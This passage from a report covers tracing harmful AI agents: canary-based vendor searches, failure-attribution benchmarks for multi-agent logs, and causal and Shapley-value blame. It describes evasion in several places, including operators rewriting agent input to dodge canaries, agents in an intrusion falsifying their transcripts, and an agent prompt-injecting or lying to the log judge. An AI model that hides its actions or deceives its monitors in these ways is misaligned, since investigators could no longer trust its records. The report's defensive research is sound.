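4. **Ask the vendors.** Nobody outside can tell whose model the agent uses, so the investigator sends the signals, the time window and a threshold m to every participating vendor.
5. **Search.** Each vendor counts how many of the k signals appear in the input of each session that was active in the window. It lists the sessions that contain at least m.
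6. **Follow up.** The vendor can warn, slow down or suspend the accounts on the list, or pass the results to the investigator.

The search runs inside the vendor, so the investigator doesn't see the text of unrelated sessions.

In the simplest case, k and m are both 1 and the signal is a random string. If the pensioner mentions an invented case number that appears nowhere else, one match is enough. Chocron and colleagues also count as a signal any passage of the agent's input that is long enough to be unique in the window, so something the pensioner has already written might also work.

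Investigators have used a similar search at least once, in a case discussed in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025). An undercover agent had been chatting with the administrator of several child abuse sites, who described his use of ChatGPT and quoted some prompts and responses. In the first publicly known federal warrant for OpenAI user data, investigators asked for the account behind those exchanges, and OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet of data. Pfefferkorn considers a false match highly unlikely, because the account had to contain one specific prompt and two specific, lengthy responses. The suspect volunteered that text, whereas canaries are for cases where investigators have to create the evidence themselves.

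### Exact strings and recognisable traits

Chocron and colleagues call an exact string a lexical canary. A vendor can search for one quickly and with almost no risk of a false match, but ordinary processing can destroy it. A voice agent's speech recognition may transcribe a case number incorrectly, and a browsing agent may leave the canary out when it summarises a page.

A semantic canary is a trait of meaning, style or structure that can survive a change of wording. In conversations, examples include carrying one analogy through a whole explanation, citing authorities for every claim, and giving needlessly precise figures. A web page might be made to look like a charity's site or a local shop's. The vendor detects these traits with a classifier, a program trained to recognise each one.

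Plenty of innocent people cite authorities, so one trait identifies nobody, but a combination might. If each trait appears in an ordinary session with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that a session contains at least m of the k chosen traits is

P = Σ C(k, i) × q^i × (1 − q)^(k−i), summed from i = m to k,

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to pick i traits out of k. Take q = 0.15 and a window of 100,000 ordinary sessions. A search for one trait would match 15,000 of them. A search for at least three out of five would match about 2,700, and a search for all five about eight. But a strict threshold also misses the right session if even one trait gets lost on the way.

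Chocron and colleagues want the list to be long and its traits to be about equally common, so that an operator can't guess which ones the investigator picked. They had a language model propose traits, checked how often each occurred in 500 ordinary texts, and dropped the rarest and the most common. They also want each trait to carry information the agent needs, so that removing it harms the agent's work. Some of their choices fit this aim poorly. For example, one of the 30 conversational traits is a habit of inserting Latin phrases, and a scammer's agent would probably lose little without them.

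### Getting the agent to read the canary

The pensioner's case is easy because the agent reads whatever she sends. The investigator also knows almost exactly when the agent reads it, so the time window is short.

Other agents choose what to read, so the investigator has to plant canaries where they will probably go next. An agent that harasses one person will come back to that person, and one working through a company's staff list will probably reach the remaining names. Sometimes the investigator can predict only the type of target, such as small hospitals. The investigator also needs a trigger, such as an alert when somebody opens a file, to know when the agent read the canary.

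If the guess is wrong, the agent never reads the canary and the search fails, but the mistake doesn't make an innocent account match. Investigators can therefore conclude very little from a search that finds no match. The agent may have missed the canary or lost it in processing, its vendor may not have taken part in the search, or its operator may run an open-weight model on private machines, where no vendor has a log.

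The agent also has to come back. In the payment example, the fraud was complete once the payment agent P had sent the money, so a canary planted afterwards would help only if the same agents handled another purchase. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, by contrast, were on its machines for about two days. A company could prepare for agents that don't return by permanently keeping unique strings in its files, with a trigger on each, so that even the first intruder would pick some up.

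### Three tests

Chocron and colleagues tested the method in three settings.

- **Conversations.** Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, generated 200,000 conversations of twelve messages each, covering 41 everyday scenarios. About 180,000 of them served as unmarked examples. The detector read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.
- **Web pages.** The researchers took 10,000 English pages for marking from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and about 200,000 other pages as unmarked examples. The detector was a small language model that read the text.
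- **Cyber agents.** An agent running on Qwen 3.5-9B attempted fifteen exercises in which it had to break into a practice website and find a hidden piece of text. Each attempt counted as a session, and 150 unmarked sessions served for comparison.

Exact strings worked every time in conversations and cyber sessions if they reached the model. On web pages, a language model that extracted the content first sometimes dropped them, but each of the eight kinds of visible string plotted in the paper got through more than 60% of the time.

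The results for five planted traits were:

| Setting | Traits required | Marked sessions found | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Cyber sessions | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The false-positive rate for web pages is far too high for a large search. Requiring all five traits reduces it to 2.0%, but the vendor then finds only 86.3% of the marked pages.

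These rates warrant caution. The marked web pages and cyber sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, and Chocron and colleagues ran no controls of matching length. Longer texts give a detector more chances to find any trait, so some of the success may be due to length rather than the planted traits. The web test also scored pages one at a time, whereas a real agent may read dozens in a session. If the vendor counted traits across all of them, many more innocent sessions would probably reach the threshold.

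The cyber sample is very small. One false match among 150 sessions changes the false-match rate by about 0.7 percentage points. The researchers also chose the detector's sensitivity after seeing how the different settings performed. The paper mentions only 28 marked sessions for this condition, so 96.4% means 27 out of 28, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 82%. The researchers rejected any marked page on which the detector found none of the planted traits, which may have improved the result slightly. None of the three tests used a vendor's live logs.

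A small follow-up, *Canary-Based Attribution of AI Agents under Paraphrasing Attacks*, used 200 artificial chats and a cruder keyword detector. After the chats were paraphrased, the detector found 47.5% of the marked ones when it required both of two planted traits, and 78.5% when it required two out of three. Neither setting flagged any of 200 unmarked chats. This supports planting spare traits, but the sample is too small to show that false matches are rare enough. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked chats, a test of this size would find no false matches about 13% of the time.

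### When the operator tries to hide

In the table's targeted rewriting, the operator knows the full list of possible traits but not which ones the investigator chose. This barely affects the results for web pages, which repeat the same information in many places. For conversations, it defeats the five-trait search about 80% of the time. Planting more traits helps. With nine traits and a threshold of four, the vendor still found 47% of the rewritten conversations.

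Chocron and colleagues argue that hiding also damages the agent's work. In a test with nine traits, targeted rewriting removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers from the messages, which would be a serious problem for a scammer who needs the victim's details. The evidence from cyber exercises is mixed. Rewriting reduced the share that the agent solved from 39% to 17% with six traits planted, and from 31% to 9% with seven. With five, the share rose from 21% to 25%. This difference of one session out of 28 is probably noise, but the other results come from small samples too.

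An operator who also knows the threshold can avoid every match, but only by refusing all sessions that contain enough traits from the whole list to meet it. In the tests, this meant discarding 84% of ordinary conversations, 46% of web pages and 43% of cyber sessions. A scammer would lose about five out of six potential victims, but an attacker who needs only one successful break-in might accept the lost sessions.

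### Two hundred innocent matches

Even a low false-positive rate produces many false matches when the vendor searches a large number of sessions. One of the stricter settings for conversations plants nine traits and requires six. It finds 79% of marked conversations and wrongly flags 0.20% of unmarked ones. Suppose that 100,000 sessions were active in the window and one of them belonged to the scammer. The expected number of false matches is

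100,000 × 0.002 = 200.

The list would miss the scammer's session about one time in five. When the session is on the list, about 200 others are too. With the web setting that wrongly flags 10.6%, there would be 10,600 false matches.

The investigator could continue the conversation, plant a new random set of traits and keep only the sessions that match both times. If the two rounds are independent, this leaves

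100,000 × 0.002 × 0.002 = 0.4

false matches on average, and the scammer's session passes both rounds with probability 0.79 × 0.79, or 62%. The list is now short enough to check by hand. But about one time in eight, it would contain one or more innocent sessions and not the scammer's.

It is optimistic to assume that false matches are independent across rounds. A session that is long or in which the user writes elaborately contains more of the traits, whichever ones the investigator picks, so a session that matched by accident once is more likely to do so again. If a tenth of the 200 matched again, 20 would remain instead of 0.4. The 62% figure may also be too low, because an agent that preserved the traits in the first round will probably preserve them in the second.

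If the scammer's agent starts a new session between rounds, the vendor has to compare accounts instead of sessions, which makes false matches more likely for large customers. An innocent company that runs 1,000 customer-service sessions in each window has an 86% chance of at least one false match per round, and would appear on both lists about 75% of the time.

The pensioner still has the messages that the agent sent her, and the vendor could compare them with the outputs of the 200 or so sessions on the list. This might well identify the right session in a single round, unless the operator's software had altered the messages. But the vendor would have to read the conversations of 200 innocent customers. Chocron and colleagues describe the result of a search as a list of candidates for review, and they want the threshold to depend on how much harm a false match could do. A vendor could reasonably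 read a session after one match, but it should have much better evidence before it closes an account.

### Logs that expire

Vendors often delete the text before an investigation gets that far. Anthropic deletes the inputs and outputs of customers who call its models from their own software within 30 days by default, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*. Exceptions include text it needs to enforce its usage policy. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and it can approve customers for "zero data retention", which keeps their prompts and responses out of those logs.

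Vendors are still deciding how data retention should work for their most capable models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic required business customers who wanted to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of retention. Anthropic later said it would soften this rule. OpenAI instead began testing a system that looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends the company only a narrow safety signal. The system might detect a scam, but the signal contains no text that an investigator could search for a canary.

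If the investigator warned the vendor in advance, the vendor could check each call for the traits as it arrived, without storing anything. But the vendor would then be monitoring customers live after promising not to keep their text.

An investigator who acts quickly can ask for the logs to be saved. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2025) preserves user data for up to 90 days on a valid request, and for another 90 if the agency asks again. But the policy requires a request for data to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", and the account is what a canary search is supposed to find. OpenAI did respond to the warrant that Pfefferkorn describes, so in practice a specific enough text may be enough to identify the account. OpenAI also notifies users before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional, so an investigator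 who needs secrecy would probably want a court order. The policy doesn't cover private litigants, so the pensioner couldn't use it herself.

### Who may ask for a search

Most warrants name a suspect and cover that person's records. A reverse warrant starts with a place, a time or a phrase, and requires a company to search all its users' records for a suspect. EFF, a digital rights organisation, argues that such orders are often too broad to be constitutional. Stanford CIS (2026) applies the same distinction to AI companies. It contrasts the OpenAI warrant with one the FBI served on xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, when the FBI already knew whose account it wanted. It argues that American authorities need a warrant for prompts and responses in both cases.

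A canary search is a reverse search, because the vendor checks every session in the window. The closest recent ruling is *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026, in which police investigating a robbery had made Google find the phones that were near a credit union at the time. The Supreme Court held that obtaining this data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, but left a lower court to decide whether the warrant had been specific enough. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) suggests that the decision may affect other warrants that look for a suspect in a large database, such as those for search terms.

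A search for an exact string is more likely to satisfy a court than a search for traits, because the investigator made up the string and can expect it to match only the agent that read it. A search for traits may return hundreds of people whom nobody has reason to suspect, much like a warrant for everyone who looked up a certain address.

Someone with the power to order searches could also abuse it. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would resist a warrant for prompts about protests or abortion. Canaries would make such a search easier to set up. An official could put a unique string on a page about abortion clinics and ask vendors which users' assistants had read it, even if the official suspected no one of a crime. Chocron and colleagues want to limit requests to authorised parties, log them for auditing, and have someone review each result before anyone acts on it. These safeguards depend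 on who authorises the parties. A vendor can refuse requests that it considers abusive, but if it also refuses legitimate ones, this method can't trace its customers' agents.

### When agents pass the canary on

Chocron and colleagues tested only single agents, so we can only infer how canaries would behave in a chain. In the payment example, suppose the fraudster's page is still online when the buyer makes a second purchase, and the page's hosting company helps an investigator add a unique reference code beside the false bank details. The research agents R1 and R2 read the page and copy the code into their summaries. The accounts agent A then copies it into the order that P receives. The code is now in the input of all four agents, and the vendors' searches would match three accounts, belonging to the buyer, the accounting firm and the payment company.

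If the vendors also report when each session received the code, the investigator can put the agents in order, with R1 and R2 first, then A, then P. That would trace the path across three companies even if none of them had kept records. But the window has to be long enough to include the later agents, which may run hours after the first, and a longer window contains more innocent sessions. Exact strings would be more useful here than traits of style, because A's order would probably keep little of the page's style.

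The path also stops at the first agent that leaves the code out, and a missing match can mislead the investigator. If the buyer's vendor refuses to search, the earliest match is A, and the investigator might conclude that the accounting firm's agent read the fraudster's page itself.

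## Finding the faulty agent from the transcript

An investigator who has a complete log of a chain, in the right order and with the right agent named on every entry, still has to work out which agent went wrong. Developers have the same problem whenever a group of agents fails at a task, and reading the logs by hand takes a long time. Researchers call this failure attribution, and since 2025 they have been trying to get language models to do it.

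### The decisive error

A failed run often contains several mistakes, and some do no damage, for example because another agent corrects them. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) look for a mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

Let τ be the recorded run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. Keep everything before step t, replace the mistake with a correct action, and adjust the later steps so that they follow on correctly. Call the resulting hypothetical run τ(i,t). The mistake is a decisive error if

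Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0.

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts. Each failed run therefore has one culprit and one decisive step.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected the Who&When dataset to test whether models can find that step. It contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The agents were trying to answer questions that required web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. A program built 126 of the systems, one for each question, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a system designed by hand, and have 5 to 130 steps.

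Three experts divided up the logs. For each log, one expert named the agent and the step at fault, gave a reason, and noted any doubt about the label. They had doubts about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed these until all three agreed. They then checked one another's work. The whole process took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log.

This procedure doesn't show how often the experts would have agreed independently, because only one of them labelled each log in the first round. Zhang, Yin and colleagues also describe choosing the most severe of several mistakes, and they admit that severity can be subjective. The most severe mistake may not be the earliest decisive one.

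### Three ways to read a log

Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried three methods, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge.

- **All at once.** The judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The judge reads one more step at a time and decides whether it contains a mistake. The search stops at the first yes.
- **Binary search.** The judge reads the whole log and decides which half contains the mistake. It then does the same with that half, and so on until one step is left. A log of 130 steps takes at most eight rounds.

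When the judge did not know the correct answer to the agents' question, the results were:

| Method | Right agent, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 12% | 19% | 4% |
| All at once | 51% | 53% | 14% | 4% |
| Step by step | 26% | 33% | 15% | 9% |
| Binary search | 30% | 36% | 17% | 7% |

The all-at-once method was the most accurate at finding the faulty agent, at 53.5%, and the step-by-step method was the most accurate at finding the faulty step, at 14.2%. Both figures are averages over short and long logs, with and without the correct answer provided.

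On short logs, GPT-4o was probably slightly better than chance at finding the faulty step. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts random guessing at 12% on these logs. The figure for guessing that makes every method appear worse than chance looks too high, since the logs average nearly nine steps.

A judge that reads the whole log at once can compare the agents but tends to miss the exact step where the error occurred. On long logs, it still came within five steps of the right one 43% of the time, compared with 34% for a judge that went step by step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues also combined the two methods, using the whole log to choose an agent and then checking only that agent's steps. This found the right step in 12% of long logs, but used nearly nine times as many tokens as reading the log once.

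The judges did better on the dataset as a whole than on single logs. All three methods correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as responsible for the most failures. A developer can use this result to decide which agent to improve, but it is little help in deciding whether the browsing agent caused a particular loss.

### What newer models can do

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested newer models on Who&When in October:

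| Model | Right agent, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 57% | 51% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 68% | 52% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 68% | 43% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 79% | 46% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 82% | 51% | 36% |

These are large improvements on GPT-4o, especially in finding the step. The table doesn't include either company's newest models. But the test was small. The percentages are consistent with samples of 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so Opus 5's 82% would mean 23 out of 28, and its true rate could plausibly be between 64% and 92%. Zhao and colleagues tested a range of methods, including eleven language models as judges, on all 126 short logs. Their best result for finding the step was 45%.

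Some of the progress comes from better methods, not better models. In *Scope Delineation Before Localization*, Sun, Li and colleagues first draw up a short list of suspicious steps, then ask the judge to read the log with those steps in mind. One version looks for agents that exceed their authority or keep repeating a command. With GPT-4o, it found the right step in 33% of short logs and 28% of long ones. Lists of randomly chosen steps gave 32% and 15%, so the choice of steps hardly mattered on short logs but did matter on long ones.

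Small models may also have more information about the mistake than their answers contain. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find the faulty step from a model's activations. When asked directly, the small model Qwen 7B found the right step in at most 14% of short logs. The classifier found it in 48%, close to the best models in the table. When they strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that seem to locate the mistake and the parts that write the answer, the model's own score rose to 30%.

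The classifier had an advantage, though, because it learned from labelled logs in the same dataset. It may have partly learned where in a log the labelled step usually falls. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) deliberately uses a step's position as one of its clues. It generates no text and takes 79% less time than the fastest method based on a language model. A rule about position could help a developer whose system keeps failing in similar ways, but it would be poor evidence against an agent in an unfamiliar chain.

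### Making labels by rerunning the agents

Labeling a log takes a person 27 minutes, so people can't label enough failures to train a model well. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a way to produce the labels automatically. (AgentTracer, which traces prompt injections, is a different system.) They ran six multi-agent systems on coding, mathematics and general tasks, and treated failed and successful runs differently.

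1. **Correct the failed runs.** A language model, DeepSeek-R1, reads the failed run and the correct solution. Starting from the first step, it proposes a small correction, and the agents continue from there. If they still fail, it restores the original step and tries the next one. The first step whose correction leads to success becomes the label. This is counterfactual replay.
2. **Damage the successful runs.** The program picks a random step, replaces the agent's action with a faulty one and lets the agents continue. If they now fail, the damaged step becomes the label.

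This produced more than 2,000 labelled failures, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues used to train the small model Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning. Half of the reward was for naming the right agent and half was for naming the right step. A guess one step away received 61% of the credit for the step, and a guess two steps away received 14%.

When the model wasn't given the correct answers on Who&When, training raised its success at finding the faulty step from 6% to 37% on short logs and from 3% to 21% on long ones. That made it roughly as good at this task as Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model. The trained model also found the right agent in 64% of both short and long logs. Three multi-agent systems improved by 4.8% to 14.2% when given its explanations.

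Replay tests the definition more directly than an expert's opinion does, but the labels have weaknesses. The model that proposes corrections has access to the solution. It is instructed not to reveal all of it, but even a hint at an early step could make a run succeed that would otherwise have needed a later correction, which would shift the blame to the wrong agent. One replay may also succeed or fail by luck. If a run fails because of two separate mistakes, correcting only one may not be enough, and the program then finds no label and leaves the run out.

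Planted faults can be too easy to find. Zhao and colleagues planted faults in real runs by changing which earlier event a step relied on. In one version, the change left a mark that a simple check could detect every time, without any understanding of the task, so they did not count results on those runs as evidence. They also excluded Who&When Pro, a much larger collection of 12,326 runs, partly because its documentation doesn't show which planted faults came from the same original run.

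AgenTracer's gains may not carry over to other models. In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) applied its method to four other models, which identified the faulty step in only 2% to 12% of short logs. In their own method, AgentLocate, one model proposes a culprit and three copies with different instructions review the proposal. The reviewers vote, and votes count for more when the reviewer reports more confidence. The first model then trains on the votes and comments. With a small Qwen model, this method increased correct identification of the faulty agent from 31% to 69% of short logs, and of the faulty step from 19% to 38%. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 42 logs.

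### What each agent had read

Who&When records what the agents wrote but not everything they read. If an agent gives a wrong answer, the judge often can't tell whether it misread good information or received bad information. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developers could not reliably identify the culprit in at least 21% of the Who&When logs. If so, some of the labels are probably guesses, and a judge could be marked wrong for a reasonable answer.

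The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failed runs from Magentic-One, from a program that assembles a team of agents for each task, and from a coding agent whose parts count as separate agents. The logs include each agent's full input, its instructions and the design of the system. Experts first labelled the runs independently. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.72 for the faulty agent and 0.64 for the faulty step. So even with full logs, experts often disagreed about the step before they discussed it.

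Chen and colleagues tested a judge that could search the log, with and without this extra information. The judge knew the correct answer to the task.

| What the judge could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs, instructions and system design | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Everything | 66% | 30% |

The judge needed both kinds of information. In the payment example, A's input would show which account number it received, and its instructions would show that it was supposed to check. When the judge could also rerun the agents to test its hypotheses, it found the right step in 33% of runs. That is about seven more runs out of 220, a small gain for a method that needs a working copy of the whole system.

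In Magentic-One runs, the judge found the faulty step 52% of the time when the error occurred in the last third of the run, but only 8% of the time when it occurred in the first third. A bad plan at the start may look reasonable until another agent fails to carry it out. This is a serious problem for tracing harm, because the source is usually near the beginning.

The scores for identifying the faulty agent are less impressive than they look, because agents that browse the web, edit files or otherwise act on the outside world account for around half of the failures in TraceElephant. A judge could identify many of the faulty agents just by suspecting those kinds first.

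### How the definition decides the culprit

The two benchmarks also use different definitions. In a version of the payment example without the research agent R2, the accounts agent A receives the false bank details only from R1 and passes them unchecked to the payment agent P.

If R1's summary had been corrected, the supplier would have been paid. A could also have prevented the loss by checking, but that step comes later. R1 is therefore the faulty agent under Zhang, Yin and colleagues' rule.

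Chen and colleagues instead look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, defined as the smallest t for which every possible continuation of the first t steps fails. They explain that a mistake is still recoverable if a later agent has the job of catching it. In their example, one agent invents a fact and a verifier misses it two steps later, so they blame the verifier. By this rule, A is the culprit in the payment example.

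But their formula doesn't account for each agent's job. Suppose P's model would have refused one order in a hundred for no particular reason. Failure would then not be inevitable until P had paid, so the formula, taken literally, would identify P as the faulty agent. The explanation in words avoids this result, but it requires the person labelling the log to know which agents were responsible for checking.

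Zhang, Yin and colleagues' rule also depends on a judgement about what counts as a mistake, because only a mistake can be a decisive error. One could argue that R1 made none, since it accurately summarised the page it was given. The earliest mistake would then be A's, and both rules would identify the same agent. AgenTracer's replay avoids this judgement by trying a correction at every step, whether or not the agent did anything wrong, so it would probably stop at R1.

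*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* also distinguishes the decisive step from the final failure symptom, the point where the failure becomes visible. Here, the symptom could be P's payment. *DCFA* (2026) lists two more possible targets: the mistakes that set off a cascade, and every error in the run.

A judge that blamed A would therefore be right on TraceElephant and wrong on Who&When. This may explain some of the errors that Xia and colleagues observed on Who&When, where their judges often wrongly blamed agents that verify others' work. The researchers suggest that earlier mistakes first become visible at the verifier, so the judge confuses the symptom with the cause. But some judges may have identified the earlier mistake and still blamed the verifier for missing it.

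Another option is to let the judge name several agents. *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of possible errors, such as departing from the task's requirements. For each error, the judge decides whether the log supports the claim that it occurred, contradicts that claim or leaves it open, and looks for the agents responsible only if the log supports it. In the payment example, the judge could name R1 for relying on a bad source and A for skipping a check.

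Qiao and colleagues report mixed results, measured by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if the judge finds most of the faulty agents and wrongly blames few others. On Aegis-Bench, a benchmark where some runs have several faulty agents, the method raised GPT-4.1's score for naming agents from 37 to 50. On Who&When, it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 56 to 43. No model scored above 13 at matching the right agent with the right error, even after training. *ASCon* (2026) aims to identify the set of faulty steps and error types for each faulty agent.

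*Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) asks a narrower question about one action instead of looking for a single culprit. In its example, an airline agent cancels a booking. The booking number came from the customer, but the reason for the cancellation came from the airline's policy, so "where did this come from?" has two correct answers. For the payment, asking where the account number came from leads an investigator to R1 and the web page, while asking which rule governed changes to bank details leads to A's instructions.

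To find where a detail in an agent's action came from, one method gives a small open-weight model the log and two versions of the action, the original and one without that detail. It calculates how strongly each part of the log affects the model's preference between the two, and gives more weight to parts related to the question. Three small models do this separately, and if they disagree, another language model chooses among their leading candidates. The combined system found the right source for 64.5% of the test questions, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each question had only one labelled source, so the test doesn't show how well the method handles a detail that came from two sources.

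### From failed tasks to harmed outsiders

Most of these tests concern agents that got an answer wrong or failed to fix a program, and nobody outside the system was harmed. But agents can harm outsiders while succeeding at their task. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had scored well on their benchmark, a log analysis based on that score would have recorded a success, with no decisive error to find. An investigator could set Z to 1 whenever an outsider is harmed, but the judge would then have to know what each agent owed to people who were not its users.

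Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues come closer to this situation because they ask about unsafe actions and successful runs as well as failures. However, they used simulated interactions, and they state that their results do not establish what caused an action inside the model or assign responsibility to individuals.

Who&When and TraceElephant also contain only failed runs, each with a labelled culprit, so they can't measure how often a judge would accuse an agent when none had made a mistake. Suppose A had called the supplier to check, but the fraudster had taken over the supplier's phone line and confirmed the false details. A judge that has to name a culprit might still choose A. VerifyMAS at least allows the judge to reject every error on its list.

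The tests also don't show how a judge would cope with an agent trying to hide what it had done. Xia and colleagues study only failures that arise naturally. They also tried two methods designed to trace deliberately poisoned information, and neither found the right agent in more than 34% of the short Who&When logs. Investigators of a real attack may need both kinds of tool, since an attacker can plant false information and an honest agent can then fail to check it.

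The judges also depend on unaltered logs, but some agents in the Hugging Face intrusion falsified their own transcripts. An agent could also write instructions to the judge in its log, since the judge is a language model and prompt injection can work on it. A simple lie might be enough if the judge saw only the agents' outputs. If A wrote "confirmed with the supplier" beside its payment order, the judge would have little reason to doubt it and could blame only R1.

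## When several agents caused the harm together

Most methods for finding the faulty agent in a transcript identify only one agent, but several agents contributed to the loss in the payment example.

Under the usual legal test, an act is a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened "but for" that act. The accounts agent A and the payment agent P both meet this test. The research agents R1 and R2 do not, because each supplied the same false details, and the harm would still have happened if only one of them had done so.

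Lawyers know this problem from cases about fires. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) discusses an example from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs. Two campers each leave a fire burning, and the fires join and destroy a hunting lodge that either fire would have destroyed alone. The Restatement treats each camper's negligence as a cause. Some legal scholars reach the same result with the NESS test, which counts an act as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. R1, A and P are enough to produce the loss without R2, but A and P alone are not, so R1 is a cause. The same reasoning makes R2 a cause.

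### How Halpern and Pearl define a cause

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a more general definition, which *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) calls the most influential of its kind, judging by citations. The definition describes events with variables and equations. In the payment example, each agent gets a variable that is 1 if the agent acts as it actually did and 0 if it acts in a way that could have prevented the loss. The loss occurs if A and P are both 1 and at least one of R1 and R2 is 1.

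Halpern and Pearl's original definition applies the "but for" test under changed circumstances. If R2 is set to 0, the loss depends on R1, so R1 is a cause. A further condition limits which changes are allowed, because otherwise almost anything could be a cause.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposes a stricter rule, under which the test may hold other variables at their actual values but may not change them. R2 did supply the false details, so the test can't set R2 to 0. R1 and R2 are then a cause only together, and each is "part of a cause". This wording distinguishes two agents that were each enough from two that were both needed.

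The stricter rule also handles backups. Suppose A uses whichever summary arrives first, which is R1's. Without R1, A would have used R2's summary and the loss would still have happened. But A did not use R2's summary. If the test holds that fact fixed and corrects R1's summary, the loss disappears, so R1 is a cause and R2 is not.

To apply this, an investigator has to know which summary A used, and can't learn that from a log of everything in A's context. Halpern also admits that he knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the "right" one.

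### Degrees of responsibility and Shapley values

A definition of cause determines only whether an agent was a cause of the harm. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern add a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the agent. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six voters who chose the winner has a degree of 1.

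A and P are already decisive, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. R1 becomes decisive after one change, correcting R2's summary, so R1 and R2 each have a degree of 1/2.

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, instead divides a fixed total. Imagine adding the agents one at a time in a random order, and assigning the whole loss to the agent whose arrival makes it happen. An agent's Shapley value is its average share over all possible orders. With n agents, and v(S) equal to 1 if the group S is enough to cause the loss and 0 if not, agent i's value is

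Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

summed over every group S that leaves out i, where s is the size of the group.

Four agents can arrive in 24 orders. R1 completes the set only if A and P have both arrived and R2 has not, which happens in two orders: A, P, R1, R2 and P, A, R1, R2. Its value is therefore 2/24, or 1/12, and R2 has the same value. A and P each complete the set in 10 of the remaining 20 orders, so each has a value of 10/24, or 5/12.

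| Agent | Other changes needed (k) | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value | Share of 40,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 5/12 | 16,667 |
| P | 0 | 1 | 5/12 | 16,667 |
| R1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 3,333 |
| R2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 3,333 |

The degree of responsibility measures how close an agent came to being decisive. The degrees here add up to 3, not 1, so they can't serve as shares of the total blame, but Shapley values can. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) restates a proof that Shapley values are the only method that always divides the whole total, treats agents with equal contributions equally, and bases each agent's blame only on what it contributes. The paper also shows that, under this method, an agent can sometimes get more blame for behaving better while the others behave as before.

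Shapley values also depend on how many agents the investigator counts. If the buyer had run only R1, every agent would have been necessary and the buyer's share would have been 1/3. With R1 and R2 it is 1/6, and with ten research agents repeating the same details it would be 1/66. An operator could therefore reduce its share by running more copies of a careless agent. Counting companies instead of agents prevents this, because the buyer's share is then 1/3 however many agents it runs.

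Missing records cause a similar error. An investigator who never learns of R2 will give R1 a share of 1/3 instead of 1/12. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a principle that would rule this out: no agent should receive more blame just because the investigator is uncertain about how the agents behave. The principle is named after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer. In their simulations, the methods that assigned more blame in total were usually less robust to such uncertainty.

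### Why P scores as high as A

Both measures depend only on whether the agent's act was necessary for the loss, and P's payment was as necessary as A's order. Neither formula includes a term for duties, so it makes no difference that only A neglected one.

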